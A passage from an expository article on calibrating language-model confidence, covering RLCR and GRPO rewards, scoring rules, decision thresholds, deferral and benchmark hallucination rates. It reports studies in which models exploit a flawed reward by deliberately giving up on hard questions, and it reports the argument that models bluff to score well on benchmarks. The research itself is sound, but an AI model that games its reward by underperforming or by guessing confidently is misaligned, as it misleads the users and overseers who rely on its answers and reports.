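Supervised fine-tuning gave a lower ECE than RLVR in all twelve comparisons, which covered these questions, a second set of the same kind and two content-moderation tests. RLVR did not raise ECE in any of them. The models were already close to certain before training, and RLVR made them more accurate without changing that. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the reward from the effect of reasoning, because only the RLVR models reasoned before answering.

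Reasoning probably accounts for much of the overconfidence, because the answer token mostly copies the conclusion of the reasoning. When Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models, the answer token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of them. They then replaced the reasoning for a question with reasoning from another question that led to a different option. The model switched to that option in at least 92% of cases and still gave it a probability near 1.

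They therefore took the answer token out of the GRPO update and trained it separately with cross-entropy. The target was certainty when the answer was right and an equal probability for every option when it was wrong. This gave a lower ECE than ordinary GRPO in all twelve comparisons, usually at similar accuracy. It should still leave some overconfidence, because on a two-option question where the model is right 70% of the time, the average target for its chosen option is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

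### Outcomes that are truly random

Some outcomes, such as the result of a noisy experiment, are uncertain however well a model reasons. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of such outcomes. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. This is a proper scoring rule, so honest probabilities should have earned the highest reward on average.

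In the simplest experiment, 10,000 questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own chance of a "yes". A minimal model learned to assign each category a probability between 0.01 and 0.99. Trained with GRPO, it assigned 0.99 to every category whose true chance was above one half and 0.01 to every category whose true chance was below one half, giving an ECE of 0.239. Two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO, gave an ECE of 0.005 or less with the same reward.

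The result held for a real language model, Qwen3-4B, which was trained on experimental results to predict whether turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in cells. On genes left out of training, ECE was 0.292 with GRPO and at most 0.040 with the alternatives. All the methods had similar accuracy, 67% or 68%, because a yes-or-no prediction depends only on whether the probability is above one half.

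The cause is GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose the true chance is 0.7 and a group contains two predictions, 0.7 and 0.8. If the outcome is "yes", the prediction of 0.8 scores higher by 0.134. If it is "no", it scores lower by 0.405. On average it does worse, since

$$0.7 \times 0.134 - 0.3 \times 0.405 \approx -0.03$$

But dividing by the standard deviation turns any two different rewards into +1 and −1. The prediction of 0.8 now gets +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, an average of +0.4, so GRPO reinforces it. By the same arithmetic, GRPO favors 0.9 over 0.8, and the predictions move to the extreme. In larger groups the distortion is weaker but goes in the same direction. Without the division, GRPO was as well calibrated as the other algorithms.

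This fault is separate from the incentive that a 0/1 reward creates. Even with a reward designed to improve calibration, the algorithm can undo the improvement.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues proposed such a reward, which they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They also removed the division by the standard deviation. The model reasons, gives an answer, writes a short analysis of what could be wrong with it, and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

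$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

An answer given with 0.9 confidence scores 0.99 if right and −0.81 if wrong. At 0.3 confidence, the scores are 0.51 and −0.09.

If the answer has a true chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true chance that its answer is right. Its average reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.49, and one with a 60% chance gets 0.36.

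RLCR gives a model less incentive to improve on hard questions than RLVR does. Under RLVR, the expected reward is $p$, the chance of a right answer. Raising $p$ from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the expected reward under RLVR but only 0.0075 under RLCR.

Damani and colleagues trained models on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For many of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. This table compares the resulting models on HotpotQA and on their average across the six other datasets.

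| Confidence signal | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, answer tokens | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLVR, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

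On HotpotQA, RLCR cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and lost less than one point of accuracy. The classifier, a second 7B model trained to predict whether the first was right, came close. The probabilities of the RLVR model's answer tokens were far too high, but they separated right from wrong answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did. Recalibrating them on labelled HotpotQA questions could therefore have given a useful signal without RLCR. RLCR's advantage is clearer on the other sets, where it had the best AUROC and the lowest ECE, although that ECE was still large at 0.21.

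When training used maths problems instead, RLCR lowered ECE on maths from 0.26 to 0.10, and its accuracy was 72.7%, against 72.9% for RLVR. On other subjects it lowered ECE from 0.49 to 0.25 but was 1.6 points less accurate. A short stage of supervised fine-tuning beforehand improved calibration further, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in its place. Adding a short instruction against this to the prompt brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

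Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Asking the RLVR model to write the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The improvement was smaller with Qwen3-8B as the starting model, where RLCR lowered ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

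The squared penalty may look interchangeable with other proper scoring rules, but some of them make a deliberately wrong answer the best choice. With a logarithmic penalty, the reward is $1 + \ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. Stating the true chance is still best for any given answer, and earns on average

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.5$ the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.693, or about −0.19. If the model instead gives an answer that is certain to be wrong, with a confidence of 0, its reward is $\ln 1 = 0$. Giving its best answer with a calibrated confidence has a higher expected reward only if that answer's chance of being right is above about 0.65.

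Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a small prediction game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the squared penalty, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. With the logarithmic penalty, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy was zero. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic penalty did not cause this collapse, and accuracy was 59.5%.

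*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) identifies which rewards are open to this exploit. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer given with confidence $q$, and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. If a model maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true probability $p$ of being right, a small increase in $p$ changes that expected reward at the rate $f(p) - g(p)$. Improving its answers therefore never lowers the expected reward as long as a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one given with the same confidence. Since $f$ should rise with confidence and $g$ should fall, it is enough to check this near zero confidence.

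With a squared penalty of weight $k$, a right answer given with almost no confidence earns a reward of about $1-k$, while a wrong answer given with the same confidence earns about 0. The reward is therefore exploitable only when $k$ is greater than 1, and RLCR uses $k = 1$. The logarithmic penalty fails because $\ln q$ has no lower limit. Limiting the stated confidence to a range such as 0.005 to 0.995 and giving the penalty a small enough weight prevents this.

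Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on four sets of questions to see whether models find the exploit in practice. The table shows accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random from each question.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR's reward | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Squared penalty with double weight | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
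| Logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The models gave up mostly on the hard questions, as the theory predicts, sometimes by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems, both exploitable rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. But on BigMath, the double-weight penalty lowered accuracy by less than half a point at every level of difficulty, even though accuracy on the hard problems was only about 32% and giving up on them would have earned a higher reward. The theory identifies what a model could gain by giving up, but it doesn't predict whether the model will learn to do so in training.

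Rewards that cannot be exploited can still favour one kind of error. RLCR's penalty is symmetric. If the true chance is 0.7, stating either 0.9 or 0.5 lowers the expected reward by 0.04. Another reward in the study gives $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. With this reward, stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.130, while stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.047, so a model that has not learned its exact chances should err on the low side. Other rewards favour overconfidence, and rewarding correctness alone is the extreme case.

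The trained models mostly followed this order, with overconfidence falling as the reward penalized it more. But rewards that were safe from the exploit did not always produce accurate models. On the easy DeepMath problems, the model trained with the reward most biased towards caution reached only 33.1% accuracy, compared with 53.1% for the model rewarded for correctness alone.

### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

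Damani and colleagues proved that the most accurate answer, given with an honest confidence, earns the highest RLCR reward. Ma and colleagues argued in March 2026 that accuracy and calibration nevertheless conflict during training. In their analysis, a model's more confident responses are more often right. An overconfident model can lower its average confidence by giving those responses less often, but this also makes right answers rarer, so improving calibration this way reduces accuracy.

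The argument has two weaknesses. It treats confidence as a fixed property of a response, but a model trained with RLCR can keep its answer and learn to state a confidence of 0.7 instead of 0.9. The calculation also treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target for its confidence, although getting more answers right narrows the gap between the two. With a squared penalty, including this effect is enough to remove the conflict.

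A simpler reason to separate the two aims is that RLCR gives one reward to the whole response. A right answer with 0.3 confidence gets a reward of 0.51, and the same answer with 0.9 confidence gets 0.99. The reasoning therefore gets less credit in the first case, even though it reached the same answer.

Ma and colleagues' method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness and gives the tokens of the stated confidence a separate reward. That reward is the negative of the absolute difference between the confidence and a target. The target is a weighted average of the response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right answers in its group of attempts. If six of eight attempts are right and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one.

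Over the five maths sets, DCPO had an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. When the researchers stopped separating the rewards but kept the rest of the method, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. This result is better evidence for separating the rewards than the theory is. The difference from RLCR is harder to judge, because both methods scored 90.2% on MATH-500, the largest of the sets. On the 2024 AIME, DCPO scored 41.6% and RLCR 32.8%, a difference of fewer than three of the competition's 30 problems.

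Damani and colleagues had tried a related separation, applying the squared penalty only to the analysis and confidence of a finished RLVR model. Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.0%, but ECE was 0.08 and AUROC was 0.53, both worse than for RLCR. Separation may therefore work better when the model learns to answer and to judge its answers at the same time.

DCPO's confidence reward has a flaw of its own, since, as Tan and colleagues note, absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. If an answer is right 70% of the time and the target is simply 1 or 0, the expected penalty is

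$$0.7(1-q) + 0.3q = 0.7 - 0.4q$$

which is smallest at full confidence. The group's share of right answers counteracts this. Even so, the version with only individual results had an ECE of 0.138, better than the 0.209 of the version with only group shares. Training lasted about 120 steps, perhaps too few for the flaw to take full effect.

The loss of accuracy from RLCR varies between studies. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, October 2026) compared RLCR with RLVR on three models. All the results below are for models trained and tested on maths, and ECE is calculated from their stated confidence.

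| Study and model | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee, distilled Llama-8B | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 56.5% | 0.37 | 0.14 |

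In every maths comparison, RLCR was better calibrated than RLVR but less accurate, usually by about two points or less. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the RLVR model scored 60.4% when it did not have to state a confidence, so part of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy may come from asking for a confidence. Both later studies also promoted their own methods, so their researchers had less reason to tune RLCR carefully. Outside maths, Lee and Lee found RLCR more accurate than RLVR for two of the three models. Its ECE there was between 0.20 and 0.28.

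Their own method requires the model to state a second confidence, this one in its reasoning. If the answer is right, the method penalises any gap between the two confidences. If the answer is wrong, it penalises confidence in the reasoning. On the Llama model, this recovered more than half of the lost accuracy and lowered ECE on other subjects from 0.28 to 0.19.

All these methods are limited in practice because reinforcement learning can only choose among the confidences a model actually states. If the model states 95% in every attempt, the reward cannot favour a lower number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such a narrow starting range limits what models learn, and that a supervised warm-up with more varied confidences improves both calibration and discrimination. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) avoids sampling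 a number by reading the confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens and training that probability directly by regression.

### The answers are still concentrated

A calibrated stated confidence does not make the model's answer probabilities calibrated. Take again the questions where one answer is right 70% of the time and the other 30%. Under RLCR, a model that always gives the first answer and states 0.7 earns 0.49. A model that gives the two answers in proportion, each with an honest confidence, earns

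$$0.7 \times 0.49 + 0.3 \times 0.09 = 0.37$$

The reward therefore still pushes the probability of the first answer towards 1. Someone who sampled this model twenty times would get the same answer every time and might conclude that it was certain. Its semantic confidence would be 1, although it correctly stated 0.7 each time.

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) measured calibration and the variety of answers on medical cases in which several diagnoses could fit the symptoms. The ECE of stated confidence was 0.34 after RLVR and 0.02 after RLCR. But the diagnoses were less varied after RLCR, with 50% of three sampled diagnoses distinct, compared with 62% after RLVR. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, 59% of answers were distinct after RLVR and 62% after RLCR, and ECE was 0.48 and 0.13 respectively.

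Their remedy is to train the model to list three different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward counts the right answers and subtracts the average squared error of the three confidences. On the medical cases, this raised the share of right diagnoses among the three from 65% to 77% and used fewer than half as many tokens as three separate responses. However, the diagnosis listed first was right in 43% of cases, compared with 55% for ordinary RLCR.

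Listing answers did not always improve calibration either. On the HotpotQA questions, the ECE of the first answer rose from 0.13 to 0.31. The models tended to make their three confidences add up to 1, even though the right answer was usually not on the list.

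## Answering, abstaining or passing a question on

A model's confidence begins to affect decisions when someone uses it to choose which answers to accept. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ points and abstaining earns nothing. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns, on average,

$$p - c(1-p) = (1+c)\,p - c$$

which is positive when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

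The fraction on the right is the decision threshold. It is 0.5 when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, 0.75 when the penalty is three times the reward, and 0.9 when it is nine times the reward.

### What miscalibration costs

The model in the earlier example answered 100 questions, getting 35 of 50 right at a confidence of 0.9 and 30 of 50 at 0.6. At $c = 3$ the threshold is 0.75, so a user who trusts these confidences accepts the answers at 0.9 and rejects the rest. The 35 correct answers earn 35 points and the 15 wrong ones lose 45, an average loss of 0.2 points per accepted answer. If the model had reported a confidence of 0.7 for those answers, matching its accuracy, the user would have rejected them and lost nothing.

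At $c = 1$ the same miscalibration is harmless, because the threshold is 0.5 and the user accepts every answer whether the model states 0.9 or 0.7. The table shows the total points at three penalties, including the totals for a model that states its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

| Confidences | ECE | $c = 1$ | $c = 2$ | $c = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as given | 0.10 | 30 | 5 | −10 |
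| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0 | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.65 for every answer | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

At $c = 2$, where the threshold is two-thirds, the overconfident model scores higher than the perfectly calibrated constant. The overconfident model's probabilities are wrong, but the user can still use them to identify which half of the answers is worth accepting.

More generally, if answers with some stated confidence are right with frequency $r$, and the threshold is $t$, accepting them scores an average of $(1+c)(r-t)$ per question. Miscalibration therefore lowers the score only when the stated confidence and $r$ lie on opposite sides of $t$, and the average loss per question is then $(1+c)|r-t|$. On the hundred questions, this happens when $c$ is between about 2.3 and 9, and the average loss on each answer at 0.9 grows from 0 to 2 points over that range. When $c$ is above 9, even a user who trusts the stated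 0.9 will abstain.

Underconfidence can lead users to reject good answers. If 45 of the 50 answers at 0.6 had been right, a user with a threshold of 0.75 would still have rejected them all, giving up 0.6 points per question. Something similar could happen with the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested on grade-school maths, whose most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a modest share of the samples. Rejecting a good answer loses at most the 1 point it would have earned, while accepting a bad one can lose up to $c$ points. When the penalty for mistakes is large, overconfidence can therefore lose many more points than underconfidence.

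### Calibration decision loss

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, turn this into a general measure. For a single decision, they compare what people earn by trusting the stated probabilities with what they would earn if each probability were replaced by its observed frequency. If $U$ is the payoff, $a^*(p)$ the best action when the probability is $p$, and $\hat p_i$ the observed frequency for all cases with the stated probability $p_i$, the loss over $N$ cases is

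$$\text{CFDL}_U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[U(a^*(\hat p_i), y_i) - U(a^*(p_i), y_i)\bigr]$$

The calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest calibration fixed decision loss (CFDL) over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1 and any number of available actions.

Hu and Wu give the example of a weather forecaster who alternates between forecasting a 40% and a 60% chance of rain. It rains on 20% of the 40% days and 80% of the 60% days, so ECE is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts would never change what they do. But someone who minds getting wet more, and takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 30%, will carry one on the 40% days even though the actual chance is only 20%.

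ECE limits how large the worst loss can be, but only loosely:

$$\text{ECE}^2 \le \text{CDL} \le 2\,\text{ECE}$$

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, describe cases near both limits. Suppose a forecaster always gives 50% for an event that happens 55% of the time, so its ECE is 0.05. Someone guessing the outcome from this forecast has no reason to prefer either side and may choose the less likely one, which is right 45% of the time instead of 55%. This loss of 0.10 in accuracy is twice the ECE.

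If the forecasts are instead spread evenly from 0.05 to 1, and each is 0.05 too high, ECE is again 0.05. But at any single threshold, the error changes the decision only for forecasts just above it, about one in twenty. The true frequencies for those forecasts are close to the threshold, so the worst loss is only about 0.0025.

On the hundred questions, CDL is about 0.11, slightly above the ECE of 0.10. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, the loss is only 0.025 at $c = 3$ and zero at $c = 1$. ECE therefore overstates the loss for both of these decisions, but not for the worst possible one.

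A developer whose model has many users does not know their thresholds, which is a reason to want a low CDL. Gopalan and Hu prove that if probabilities are perfectly calibrated, someone who relies on them alone can do no better than to act as if they were true. They also prove the converse, that if this holds for every decision, the probabilities must be calibrated. For someone with one known decision, the stated probabilities only have to fall on the correct side of one threshold, and the simplest test is to add up the payoff on labelled examples.

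### Moving the threshold when only a bound is known

A user with no labelled examples from the intended use may still be able to guess how large the calibration error could be. For this case, Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, work out which threshold minimises the largest possible regret. Regret here is the payoff lost compared with the best threshold in hindsight.

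Suppose no stated probability is off by more than $\alpha$. Accepting an answer stated at $s$ then loses, at worst, an amount proportional to $t-(s-\alpha)$, because the answer may be right with frequency only $s-\alpha$. Rejecting it loses, at worst, an amount proportional to $(s+\alpha)-t$, because it may be right with frequency $s+\alpha$. These worst-case losses are equal when $s=t$, so for thresholds between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ the cautious choice is to leave the threshold at $t$.

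Closer to 1, the balance changes because no frequency can exceed 1. Rejecting an answer then gives up at most $1-t$, and setting this equal to $t-(s-\alpha)$ gives a new threshold of

$$2t - (1-\alpha)$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and a mistake loses 12 points, the ordinary threshold is 0.923 and the cautious one is 0.946. If a mistake loses 19 points or more ($c \ge 19$), the cautious rule rejects every answer. When the ordinary threshold is near 0, the cautious one is lower instead of higher. For example, if a treatment's benefit to a sick patient is 19 times its harm to a healthy one, the ordinary threshold is 0.05. If the predicted risks could be off by 0.08, the cautious threshold is 0.02, and a patient with a predicted risk of 0.04 should receive the treatment.

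Knowing only the ECE gives a weaker guarantee, because the errors might all fall on a few answers. If ECE can be as large as $\alpha$, the threshold changes over the same ranges but moves further. Above $1-\alpha$ it becomes $\alpha c$, so with an ECE of up to 0.1, the user should reject every answer once the penalty for a mistake reaches 10 points.

None of this helps on the hundred questions at $c = 3$, because the largest error there is 0.2 and a threshold of 0.75 lies in the range where the rule changes nothing. If the user also knew that the model is always overconfident, the same balancing argument would raise the threshold by $\alpha/2$, to 0.85, but the user would still accept the answers at 0.9. The user needs labelled answers to find out that only 70% of the answers at 0.9 are correct.

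Rothblum and Yona tested the ECE-based rule on data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, using a model that predicted death within six months. The model was less well calibrated for patients with hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. At some thresholds, using it for them was worse than treating everyone or no one. A cautious threshold set for an ECE of 0.2 effectively removed this harm. But when the model had plenty of training data, assuming such a large error gave up much of the model's benefit.

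### Better deferral with a higher ECE

A model can be less well calibrated than another and still be better at choosing which questions to leave unanswered. Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, found this with three models of 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters, trained to choose among lettered options in Chinese. The models give each option a probability without generating text. Yan and Guo recalibrated each model with a single temperature and tested it on 304,822 questions from medicine, law, finance and general subjects.

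They then ranked the answers by confidence and measured accuracy at different levels of coverage, the share of questions a model answers.

| Model | ECE | 100% coverage | 90% | 80% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 0.27% | 83.1% | 88.2% | 92.5% | 99.3% |
| 2B | 0.64% | 84.1% | 89.1% | 93.2% | 99.5% |
| 4B | 1.00% | 86.0% | 90.7% | 94.7% | 99.6% |

The 4B model has the highest ECE but the best accuracy at every level of coverage. Part of its lead comes from answering more questions correctly, so Yan and Guo also compared each model's ranking of its answers with an ideal ranking, which puts all the right answers above all the wrong ones. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the 4B model's error rate was 1.48 percentage points above the ideal, compared with 1.89 for the 0.8B model, so the 4B model also ranks its answers better.

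At $c = 3$, the 4B model would score 0.44 points per question if it answered everything, 0.57 at 90% coverage, 0.63 at 80% and 0.49 at 50%. Raising coverage from 80% to 90% lowers the score because the added answers are right only about 59% of the time, below the 75% threshold. The 0.8B model would score 0.56 at 80% coverage, so choosing the model by ECE would lose 0.07 points per question.

The 0.8B model's ECE is also low partly because it is calculated on questions pooled across subjects. The model is overconfident on general questions and underconfident on medical and financial ones, and these errors cancel when the questions share bins. Within each of the four subjects, its ECE ranges from 1.12% to 4.05%. The 4B model is better calibrated than the 0.8B model in medicine, law and finance, and worse only on general questions.

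The 4B model's pooled ECE was 1%, but on 3,151 questions from a product catalogue its ECE was 22.6% and its accuracy 64.6%. An online shop that relied on the pooled figure could therefore set a very poor threshold.

The accuracy of over 99% at half coverage may not carry over to other mixtures of questions either. About 44% of the test questions are yes-or-no questions, which the 4B model gets right 95% of the time, compared with 60% for ratings on a scale. The half the model is most confident about probably contains many of these easier questions. Yan and Guo recommend setting thresholds on labelled data from the intended application.

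### Passing questions on

Instead of leaving a question unanswered, a system can pass it to a person, a larger model or a document search. Suppose this alternative is right with probability $q$ and costs $d$ points to use. It earns $(1+c)q - c - d$ on average, so it is better than the model's own answer when

$$(1+c)(q-p) > d$$

Suppose $c = 3$, the expert is right 95% of the time, and 0.5 points are deducted for each question passed on. The model should then pass the expert every question on which its probability is below 0.825, earning 0.3 points on each on average. The overconfident model instead answers the questions it marked 0.9 and loses an average of 0.2 points on each. Its miscalibration therefore lowers its score by 0.5 points per question, more than when the only alternative was to abstain.

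Underconfidence wastes the expert's time. If 50 answers given a probability of 0.6 each have a 90% chance of being right, passing them to the expert earns 0.3 points each, while accepting them would earn 0.6. At five minutes a question, the expert would spend more than four hours reducing the expected number of errors from 5 to 2.5.

The rule compares the model with the alternative, so low confidence alone is not a good reason to pass a question on. If the question is just as hard for the expert, passing it on takes the expert's time without making a correct answer more likely. A system that uses one average value of $q$ for every question will not identify these cases.

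Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested passing questions to a document search when a model's confidence was low. They measured confidence with a version of P(True), the probability a model gives to its answer being right. On TriviaQA, the system got 95% of the largest possible gain in accuracy by searching on 58% of the questions. Searching on the same number of questions chosen at random would have produced about 58% of the gain.

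Poor calibration matters if such a system decides when to search by using a threshold calculated from costs, such as 0.825, but not if it runs a search on a fixed share of questions, which only requires ranking them. Before further training, Qwen3-4B, one of the models in the study, had an AUROC of 0.829 on TriviaQA but an ECE of 0.255, so it was better suited to searching on a fixed share than to using a threshold. Supervised fine-tuning reduced its average ECE over seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879.

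People who receive a question may have information the model lacks. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that a calibrated probability can then lead to a worse decision. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to a group of diagnoses, and 80% of them are right. A doctor who has examined the patients can see that half are certain and the other half are right only 60% of the time. With an acceptance threshold of 0.75, using the model's probability alone would mean accepting them all, but the doctor should reject the less certain half. Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend a probability that combines the model's information with the expert's, although few organisations can measure what their experts know.

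### Scoring that makes guessing pay

The penalty for a mistake also depends on who grades the answers. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Here $c = 0$, so the threshold is also 0, and any guess with a chance of being right is worth making.

Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models still make things up after post-training partly because developers tune them to do well on benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining. The models bluff, as students do in exams scored the same way. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

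Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, the second model scores 64 and the first scores 60. If each wrong answer instead loses $c$ points, the second model scores $64 - 36c$, which is below 60 when $c$ exceeds one-ninth. At $c = 1$, it scores 28.

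Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks score answers instead of adding more tests for hallucination, because a few such tests could not outweigh the many that reward guessing. They propose that the instructions state a confidence threshold $t$ and that each wrong answer lose $t/(1-t)$ points, which is the threshold formula solved for $c$. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at 0.9. The instructions need to state the threshold because otherwise they don't establish whether a model should give an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

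*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that binary grading favours guessing, but adds that reward models also contribute by giving higher scores to confident answers, as human raters often do. If so, developers would have to change their training rewards as well as their benchmarks.

The argument about scoring shows what a model should do to maximise its test results, but it does not measure how much guessing the benchmarks cause. Training with a 0/1 reward for right answers creates the same incentive more directly. A penalty for wrong answers does not give a model the information it needs to abstain well. On the hundred questions, the overconfident model would follow the rule at $c = 3$ exactly and still score −10. Since the ranking of two models can depend on $c$, a benchmark with a single penalty may favour the wrong model for users who would set a different one.

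### Guessing rates on AA-Omniscience

The AA-Omniscience benchmark does penalise mistakes. It is run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, and asks factual questions about business, law, health, software and other fields. Its net score, described in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, rewards right answers, deducts for wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. The score runs from −100 to 100, with 0 meaning as many wrong answers as right ones. This scoring rule corresponds to $c = 1$ and a threshold of 0.5.

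When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 and answered 79% of the questions correctly, even though Artificial Analysis had by then removed questions that had become too easy.

Artificial Analysis also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

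This is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not get right. In October and November 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. A model with a high rate can still know a lot. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in factual accuracy. Fable's accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and gave no full answer to 9%, so its own rate must be about 57%.

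The hallucination rate measures a model's tendency to guess when it lacks the answer. It does not measure calibration, because it does not use the model's confidence. A model that guesses on every question and correctly states a 10% chance of being right each time is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100%.

The hundred questions show how much the hallucination rate depends on the penalty. After recalibration to 0.7 and 0.6, the model's ECE is zero. At $c = 1$ it should answer everything, so all 35 questions it does not get right receive wrong answers rather than abstentions, and its hallucination rate is 100%. At $c = 3$, with the same probabilities, it should abstain on everything, and its rate is 0%.

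A model can also get a low rate by refusing most questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate at 8%. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, the similarly small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate at 1%. Neither figure shows that the model can tell which of its answers are right.

A lower hallucination rate also doesn't always mean that the answers a model gives are more reliable. Per 100 questions, Fable gets 79 right and roughly 12 wrong, so about 87% of the answers it gives are right. A model that got 40 right, got 12 wrong and declined 48 would have a much lower hallucination rate, 20%, but only 77% of its answers would be right.

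Which model is more useful depends on how heavily mistakes should be penalized. Under the benchmark's penalty of one point per mistake, a model with a 4% hallucination rate would need to get about 68% of the questions right to match Fable's net score. If the penalty were three points, it would need only about 49%.

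## Picking the best of many answers by score

Picking the highest-scoring of several sampled answers to a question doesn't require a decision threshold. Only the order of the scores matters, so applying a strictly increasing correction to them doesn't change which answer is picked, however overconfident the scorer is.

The answer with the highest score may not have the highest expected quality if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the average candidate scores 0, answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.5, but the scorer is much noisier on answers like A. Real differences in quality account for 30% of the variance in scores for answers like A and 80% for answers like B. This share is the score's reliability. If quality and noise both follow normal distributions, the best estimate of an answer's quality is its score times its reliability, which gives 0.6 for A and 1.2 for B. Applying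 the same increasing function to both raw scores can't correct the ranking, because it would still put A ahead of B.

### The optimizer's curse

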